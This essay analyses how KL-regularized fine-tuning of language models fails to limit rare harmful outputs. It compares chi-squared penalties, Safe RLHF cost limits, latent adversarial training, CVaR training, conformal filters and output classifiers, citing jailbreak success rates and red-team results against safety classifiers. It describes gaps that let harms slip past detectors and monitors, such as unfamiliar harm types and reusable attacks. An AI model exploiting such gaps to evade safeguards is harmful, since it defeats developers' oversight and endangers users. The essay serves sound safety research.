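The ratio cap still gives the strongest guarantee, but it now allows up to 500,000 incidents a day at a billion queries a day. When a cap is just high enough to let the useful response make up half of all responses, the highest possible harmful rate is half the ratio of the harm's base rate to the useful response's base rate. Strict caps therefore work best when training only has to select among responses that the reference policy already gives fairly often. If the useful response had a base rate of one in 20, a cap of 10 would be enough to make it half of all responses, and the harmful rate could not exceed one in 100 million.

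The same problem arises when training changes only the wording. A long response can drift by 10 nats without changing its meaning, but a cap of 10 on whole responses would block that drift.

### Caps on a named class of outputs

A developer can avoid most of this drawback by capping only the responses that a detector flags as harmful. Software could enforce this cap at deployment. When the trained policy produces a flagged response whose ratio is above c, the software releases it with probability c·π0(y)/π(y) and otherwise refuses to answer. No flagged response then appears more than c times as often as under the reference policy. Applied to every response from a model that had drifted by 10 nats, the same rule with a cap of 10 would let through only about one typical response in 2,200.

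Refusing every flagged response would be simpler and would eliminate the harm the detector recognizes. The cap blocks fewer harmless responses flagged by mistake, because it allows a flagged response unless training has made it much more likely. The cap has to apply to each flagged response separately, not to the flagged class as a whole. If the detector also flags one harmless response in a thousand, a cap of 10 on the class would let flagged responses grow to 1 percent of all responses, and all of them could be harmful.

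The cap doesn't limit harm that nobody has listed or that the detector misses. Suppose the detector misses 1 percent of the harmful responses, so the missed ones have a combined base rate of one in 100 billion. Training could raise that rate to one in a million with a KL divergence of about 0.00001 nats.

### Training language models with chi-squared penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a chi-squared term to the usual KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and R, the mixed penalty works almost like a ratio cap at its optimum. Write z for a response's probability ratio. In their version, which halves χ², each response's reward at the optimum equals β·(z + ln z) plus a constant. Some response must have a ratio of 1 or less, because the ratios average 1 under π0, so the constant is at least −β. It follows that no ratio can exceed

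1 + R/β.

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 for the KL penalty alone. If harmful outputs earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful output rises to about nine in a billion. Under the KL penalty alone, it rises to about one in 45,000. At a billion queries a day, that is about 9 incidents a day instead of 22,000.

The chi-squared penalty is also much larger than the KL penalty when a harmful response is sampled in training. If training has made the response a thousand times more likely, then at β = 0.1 the KL term subtracts about 0.7 from its reward and the chi-squared term subtracts about 100. But a response that occurs once in a million samples will rarely appear in training, and an occasional penalty of 100 would probably make updates erratic. The chi-squared term would also subtract about 2,200 from the reward of an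 ordinary response that had become 22,000 times as likely through small changes in wording.

Huang and colleagues modified direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Their method, χPO, replaces the log-ratio in the DPO objective with the ratio plus its logarithm. They trained Pythia-1b, a small open model, to write summaries, and GPT-4o compared them with a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won, averaged over three runs.

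| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO held up far better when training ran too long or used a weak penalty. At the best settings in the table, the two methods were within the margin of error. For the same β, χPO also stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence, so part of its advantage may come from regularizing more strongly overall. The theory assumes that the ratios of every policy under consideration are bounded, and nothing in the experiment shows that the trained network kept its ratio for unseen harmful outputs below the limit.

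Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, approach chi-squared from the problem of an imperfect reward. They assume that the reward used in training, the proxy, has a correlation ρ with the true reward on outputs of the reference policy. Measuring each reward's gain over the reference policy in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·[proxy gain − √((1−ρ²)·χ²)].

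When the right-hand side is positive, training has improved the true reward on average.

A rare catastrophe can make this guarantee misleading, because the developer has to estimate ρ from samples. Suppose ordinary samples suggest a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1 for the true reward. With a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8, the formula gives a true gain of at least 0.25. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-billion event that lowers the true reward by a million units. A sample of 100,000 responses would almost certainly miss the event, but including it reduces the real correlation to about 0.025. The same χ² and proxy gain then allow a policy that raises the event's probability to about 19 in a million, for a net loss of about 18 units.

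Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach on a language model, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Without regularization, the median true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best setting for each penalty, it rose to 16.81 under KL and 16.94 under chi-squared. The chi-squared runs varied less, but the standard deviation across the five KL runs was 0.27, about twice the difference between the two penalties, so the experiment is only weak evidence that chi-squared gives better results.

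In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, what the penalty compared often mattered more than which divergence it used. For insulin, penalizing differences in actions did not improve on the starting policy's true reward with either KL or chi-squared. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each step and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in the situations a policy reaches and its actions there cut the losses by about a third with either divergence. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they can differ for an agent that acts over many steps.

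But it is hard to estimate how much more often a policy reaches a situation. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and calculate the ratio from its output. If a destructive situation occurs once in a million tasks, that network will usually have no examples of it to learn from.

Neither paper's main results include the rate of a rare harmful output. Win rates and average rewards would look the same whether that rate was one in a billion or one in a million. Researchers could test the penalties directly by training the same model with each one, rewarding a verifiable rare event, and comparing how much more common it becomes. This seems feasible, at least for simple events, because Yang and colleagues have already estimated very small probabilities in models both smaller and larger than Pythia-1b.

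## Training and filtering aimed at the harmful event itself

Any limit on distance from the reference policy restricts useful responses along with harmful ones. A developer who can recognize the harmful event can instead penalize only that event in training or block it in use. These methods can cut the expected number of incidents, N·q, by large factors, but only if the event occurs during training and the software detects it.

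### A penalty on the event

If training subtracts H from the reward of every harmful response and keeps the KL penalty, harmful responses that earned Δr more than others now earn Δr − H more. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of the event by exp((Δr − H)/β). The new penalty alone multiplies the odds by exp(−H/β), which is about 1/22,000 when H = 1 and β = 0.1.

In the earlier example with Δr = 1, the optimum raised the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to one in 45,000, or 22,000 incidents a day at a billion queries. An event penalty of H = 1 returns the probability to one in a billion. With H = 2.05, it falls to about one in 36 trillion, which gives a 1 percent chance of any incident in a year at the same volume. Once H exceeds Δr, a weaker KL penalty (smaller β) lowers the rate further, because the event penalty is divided by β.

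Training approaches this optimum only if it samples the event. In a run of ten million responses, the direct effect of the penalty therefore fades once the event's rate falls to around one in ten million, which is still a hundred incidents a day. The model may generalize from more common harms and produce the event less often than that, but the size of H doesn't determine how much less.

Detection errors also limit how low the rate of harmful responses can go. If the detector used to apply the penalty misses 1 percent of harmful responses, the optimum at Δr = 1 still raises the rate of the missed ones to about one in 4.5 million, or 220 incidents a day, whatever the value of H.

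### When the constraint is on average harm

Safe RLHF, a widely cited method by Dai and others, uses one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, training maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost c at or below a limit d. The software does this by maximizing the average of

r − λ·(c − d),

and adjusting λ as training proceeds. A KL penalty remains alongside. The extra cost of a harmful response, multiplied by λ, plays the role of H.

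But the constraint applies to the average cost, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. Suppose a harmless response has a cost of −1, a harmful one has a cost of 10, and the limit is 0. The constraint then allows one response in 11 to be harmful. To hold the rate to one in a million, a harmful response would need a cost of about a million. And if ordinary responses already keep the average well below the limit, λ falls toward zero, and so does the penalty on harmful responses.

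*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains why developers settle for limiting the average cost of a model's responses. Requiring every possible response to have a cost below zero would be stricter, but that problem is hard to solve with neural networks.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes a constraint on the whole distribution of costs, called first-order stochastic dominance. The trained policy must be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given cost level. If the cost model assigns the harmful event a higher cost than anything else, this requires q ≤ p, which is much stronger than a limit on average cost. But training compares the two distributions using samples, and a batch of 1,000 responses is far too small to enforce the condition for rare events.

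### Producing the failures on purpose

Adversarial training supplies the examples that ordinary sampling lacks. The trainer searches for conditions under which the model fails, then trains it to respond safely under them. Searching for prompts that cause failures is slow, so latent adversarial training instead alters the model's internal activations while it processes a harmful request. The alteration pushes the model toward complying, and training teaches it to refuse anyway.

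Earlier methods mostly used one push at a time. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), for example, aims the push at a fixed harmful completion. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that this exposes the model to too narrow a range of failures. Their method learns many pushes at once, with no target text. It adds each push to the activations at an early layer, measures the average change at a later layer over a batch of harmful requests, and puts these average changes side by side in a matrix.

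The method then maximizes the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The norm can't exceed the total length of the columns, and it reaches that limit only when the columns are at right angles to one another. A large value therefore requires pushes that have strong effects, work similarly across requests and differ from one another. The resulting failures included direct compliance, role-play, code and answers in other languages.

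The researchers trained three open models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 ordinary ones and 1,000 harmless requests that sound harmful. They then tested the models against seven attacks. Five came from HarmBench, a standard collection of attacks, and the other two used translation and code. The table averages the results over the seven attacks. Harm scores run from 0 to 100, and over-refusal is the percentage of harmless requests that sound harmful that the model refused.

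| Model | Harm score before | Harm score after | Highest score on one attack, after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 4.1 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 5.3 | 11.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

The best of four earlier methods averaged 8.7, 6.3 and 10.9 on the same models. In a separate comparison on Qwen, fine-tuning on refusals without any pushes gave the lowest training loss but much higher harm scores. A model can fit its safety examples well and still fail under conditions they don't cover.

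Many mildly harmful answers can produce the same average harm score as a few severe ones, so the score is not a failure rate. As a rough illustration, though, suppose it were the share of attacks that succeed, and that one query in 100,000 were an attack. At a billion queries a day, training Qwen would then reduce successful attacks from about 2,900 a day to about 400. That reduction is valuable, but the remaining rate is still far too high for harms that must not happen even once.

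The method also starts from requests the developer already recognizes as harmful. An agent could wipe a company's records during routine maintenance without receiving any such request. To train against that failure, the developer would need realistic tasks in which it could occur and a correct action for each. Chen, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their pushes cover only straight-line changes close to the model's usual activations.

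Their training also uses a KL term, but only on harmless requests, where it keeps the model close to its original behavior. A KL term on harmful requests could work against the safety training. If the original model complies with an attack 99 percent of the time, a model that always refuses has a KL divergence from it of at least 4.6 nats on that prompt.

### Training on the worst outcomes

A developer may have only a score that is lower for worse responses, rather than a detector that sorts them into harmful and harmless. The developer can then train for conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average score over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose one model's responses score 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4, 2 and −6, and a second model's all score 4. The first model has the higher average, 5 against 4. At α = 20 percent, its CVaR is −2, the average of 2 and −6, while the second model's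 is 4. Training for CVaR would therefore favor the second model.

Training usually relies on an equivalent formula. For a reward Z, the CVaR is the largest value that

η − (1/α) · average of max(η − Z, 0)

can take for any threshold η. In the example, η = 2 gives 2 − 5 × 0.8 = −2. With this formula, the software can learn the threshold along with the policy instead of sorting each batch.

CVaR, the average reward over the worst fraction α of responses, increases the weight of a rare event by at most a factor of 1/α. Suppose ordinary responses earn 1 and a catastrophe earns −100. At a rate of one in a thousand, catastrophes lower the average reward from 1 to 0.899 and the CVaR at α = 1 percent from 1 to −9.1. At one in a million, they lower the CVaR only to 0.99. In a million responses, the worst 1 percent consists of one catastrophe and 9,999 ordinary responses, so most of the training effort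 goes into the ordinary ones.

Setting α to one in a million would focus the objective on the catastrophe, but training would then need about a million responses to get one that counts toward the average. A smaller α therefore runs into the same shortage of samples as an event penalty.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. Training began with full batches, so that the model could learn from good responses, and gradually narrowed to the responses with the lowest returns. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The tail here consists of difficult prompts, which are easy to find, so the result doesn't show that the method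 suppresses rare responses to ordinary prompts.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it is. They compared it with models each trained for one fixed α. The table gives results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on a safety task and the film review task. Higher scores are better.

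| Training objective | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the safety task, training on the worst 10 percent greatly improved the worst fifth of responses and slightly improved the broader average. On film reviews, it seemed to improve one at the expense of the other, but scores varied by about 0.25 between runs, so the differences are uncertain. Automated models produced most of the scores, though a separate language model acting as judge gave broadly similar results.

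The smallest α in this training was 10 percent, which gives a rare event ten times its usual weight. Both studies place the KL penalty inside the CVaR, so a response that has become much more likely counts as a worse outcome. At β = 0.1, a thousandfold increase in a response's probability lowers its reward by 0.69. The KL term therefore has more influence in the tail than in an ordinary average, but a one-in-a-million response still contributes almost nothing at α = 10 percent.

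### Calibrating a filter with a guarantee

Conformal methods use labeled examples to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to limit the CVaR of harm without retraining the model.

The developer collects a sample of prompts and generates several responses to each. People and an automated scorer both rate how harmful the responses are. For any threshold, the software keeps the responses that the scorer rates below it and records the worst human rating among those kept for each prompt. Raising the threshold can only add responses, so it never lowers this worst rating. The software then picks the highest threshold at which an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of these ratings stays within the target. In use, the model generates responses until one scores below the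 threshold, or declines to answer.

The true CVaR is then at or below the target with 95 percent confidence, even if the scorer often disagrees with people. With a poor scorer, however, the model has to discard more responses. The preferred version's guarantee is approximate and improves as the sample grows. Other versions have guarantees that hold for any sample size but are more conservative. All versions require future prompts to come from the same distribution as the rated ones. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), which extends conformal control of CVaR to model training, has a similar limitation.

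Chen, Shen and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA 2 7B with 10,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, 6,000 of which they used to choose the threshold. A standard toxicity model took the place of the human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it was the scorer. All versions met their targets.

The guarantee holds, but it only weakly limits rare catastrophes. The strictest target in the experiment was an average toxicity of 0.15 over the worst 10 percent of cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model could meet that target even if 1.5 percent of its responses scored 1, which would be 15 million responses a day for a model answering a billion queries a day.

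More data tightens the guarantee slowly. With 6,000 rated prompts, the simplest of the conservative versions assumes that the top 1.75 percent of the distribution has the worst possible score. Shrinking that share to one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion rated prompts. The approximate version makes no such assumption, but if the sample doesn't contain the harmful event, neither the estimated risk nor its margin of error reflects it.

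### Filtering outputs in use

An output classifier reads a response and blocks it if it looks harmful. This works even if the harmful event never occurs during training. If the classifier catches 99 percent of harmful responses, a thousand incidents a day become ten. At the base rate of one in a billion, keeping the chance of any incident in a year to 1 percent would require the classifier to miss only one harmful response in about 36,500.

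The first calculation assumes that the classifier is equally likely to miss any harmful response. Suppose instead that it misses 1 percent of familiar harms and all of an unfamiliar kind that makes up 5 percent of incidents. About 60 incidents a day would then get through instead of ten. The classifier's catch rate on a test set of only familiar harms wouldn't show this.

A classifier used in training can lose most of its value as a filter in deployment. In the event penalty example, the remaining 220 incidents a day were the ones the detector missed, so running that detector on the model's outputs would stop none of them. A different classifier that caught 99 percent of them would leave about two a day.

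False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. At a billion queries a day, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless responses flags about a million of them. If a thousand of the billion responses are harmful, only about one flagged response in a thousand is harmful. Reviewing one day's flags at a minute each would take more than 16,000 hours. Automatic blocking avoids that work but refuses many legitimate users. Monitoring that only alerts staff afterwards helps with repeated harm, but it can't stop a single command from wiping a company's records.

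Anthropic has published measurements from its classifiers that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version, run in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, flagged 0.05 percent of queries. At that rate, a billion queries would produce 500,000 flags. Some of those would be correct, so the false alarm rate is at most 0.05 percent.

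The newer system first checks every exchange with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the model's own activations. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a separate language model, and the system then combines the two scores. It needs 3.5 percent of the extra computation that the previous generation used.

Combining filters helps only to the extent that they miss different responses. When Cunningham and colleagues compared predictions on attempted attacks, the probe's predictions agreed less closely with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' predictions agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier gave the best protection.

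In about 198,000 attempts, paid testers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to most of a set of test questions. The previous generation had 13 in about 695,000 attempts. Neither figure is a miss rate, because many attempts were unsuccessful variations and a single working attack can be reused. The improvement is also uncertain, because at the old rate, 198,000 independent attempts would produce one or no vulnerabilities about 12 percent of the time.

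### What the KL penalty does without a list

For harms the developer can describe, these methods reduce N·q far more than a KL penalty does. The table compares what each method requires in advance.

| Method | What the developer must supply | Effect on a rare harm that nobody anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A reference policy | Almost none |
| Event penalty or cost limit | A detector or cost model for the harm | Only through generalization |
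| Latent adversarial training | Requests that invite the harm, with safe responses | May extend to similar harms |
| CVaR training | A score that ranks the harm below ordinary responses | Some, if the score is low and training samples it |
| Conformal control | Human ratings on prompts like those in use | None, if the ratings contain no example |
| Output classifier | A definition or examples of the harm | Only if it resembles a known harm |

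Only the KL penalty works without a description of what could go wrong. It discourages widespread drift of any kind, and in experiments by Kaczér and colleagues it greatly reduced common harmful answers. A list of prohibited outputs might have missed many of those answers.

Developers did not introduce the KL penalty to control one-in-a-million events, so its weakness in the tail is a reason to add other safeguards, as much of the research already does. For example, the Safe RLHF objective, as given in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), contains both a KL penalty and a separate limit on harm. The two can support each other, because a cost model is more reliable on text similar to its training data, and the penalty helps keep outputs close to such text.

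This division of labor is the best defense of the KL penalty, and it shows that the penalty is useful. But it leaves no effective safeguard against rare harms that nobody has described. Anthropic's weapons classifiers, for example, aren't designed to flag a command that deletes a customer database. If no one has built a detector for that command, the KL penalty may be the only restraint on it during training, and if the command occurs once in a million outputs, the penalty subtracts less than a millionth of a unit of reward.
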